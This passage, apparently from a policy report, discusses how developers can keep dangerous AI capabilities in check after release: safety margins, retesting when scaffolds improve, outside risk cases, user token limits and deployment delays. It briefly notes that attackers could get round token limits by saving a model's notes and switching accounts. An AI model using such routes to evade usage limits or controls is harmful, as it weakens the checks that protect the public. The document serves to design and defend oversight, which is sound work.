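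A margin for later gains covers unknown methods, at the price of safeguards that may prove unnecessary. AISI's cybersecurity results give a rough idea of the size, since a larger token budget made one recent model's time horizon about six times as long. Suppose a developer tested with the smaller budget and added safeguards when the measured horizon reached a sixth of the dangerous level. If horizons double every 4.7 months, the safeguards would begin about

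$$4.7 \times \log_2 6 \approx 12 \text{ months}$$

earlier than without the margin. During that year, some legitimate users would face refusals and checks for no benefit. Nobody can say whether six is the right number, which is the main objection and the reason Anthropic gave up its own buffer. A rough margin still seems better than none, because leaving it out assumes that people will find no better methods after release.

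Developers can also retest a model when scaffolds improve. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public leaderboards for methods that work on similar models. Scaffolds change too often for a full retest each time, so a developer would need a rule, such as rerunning a small set of tests for dangerous abilities whenever a new method raises scores on a public benchmark by ten points. This would take much less staff time and compute than a full evaluation. The main objection is that retesting comes too late, since other people already have the method by then and criminals may never publish theirs. Retesting also helps only if the developer acts on a bad result, and Goemans and colleagues point out that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

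Paying outsiders to find better methods can be cheap, as Palisade's prizes were, but developers can't safely hold open contests to make biological weapons. Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators pay independent experts to write a "risk case" against release, and that regulators consider it alongside the developer's safety case. The proposal draws on an analysis of the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft. The researchers want experts to put at least as much effort into the risk case as into the safety case, so it could be expensive.

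Independence is the harder problem, because outsiders need confidential access and the developer can attach conditions to it. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Developers could also limit the compute or tools that ordinary users get, and give full access only to people they have checked. A limit below 30 million tokens, for example, would have prevented every completion of the 32-step simulated attack in AISI's tests. It would also hinder honest users with long tasks and widen the usage gap. The main objection is that attackers could save the model's notes and continue from another account. A better scaffold might also fit the whole attack within the limit.

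Slower release gives evaluators more time. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a legal waiting period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, before a developer may use a new model internally for anything except safety testing. Even 90 days is short compared with the seven or eight months that several known discoveries took, though a dedicated team might work faster than the public did. The proposal would allow further training during the wait, because delaying it could let better training methods accumulate unused and would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

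The drawback is that staff and customers get useful models later. The main objection is competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. A law covering every developer in a country would solve part of this problem, but developers abroad could still continue.

### Why public weights rule out later withdrawal

Retesting and limits on use depend on the developer's control of the model. Companies can withdraw a closed model quickly, as Anthropic did when it suspended access to Claude Fable 5 three days after release. Once people have downloaded or stolen a model's weights, the developer can't switch off their copies, monitor them or limit how many tokens they use. Clymer and colleagues therefore accept monitoring of new scaffolds as a substitute for a large margin only if the weights are secure.

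For a closed model, the allowance $h$ has to cover the gains that people might make before the next review. For public weights, it has to cover gains from every method, including fine-tuning, that anyone might find while copies remain useful. The 18-point margin in the earlier example might be enough for six months of controlled access but not for a permanent release. OpenAI adjusts its tests for this to some extent. If it plans to release a model's weights, it says evaluators should take steps such as fine-tuning the model.

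Retesting a public model can still warn the people it might harm. For example, if the model is good at finding flaws in a certain program, the program's maintainers can look for those flaws and repair them before attackers exploit them. Such warnings work much better for software than for biological weapons, because a new vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software update.
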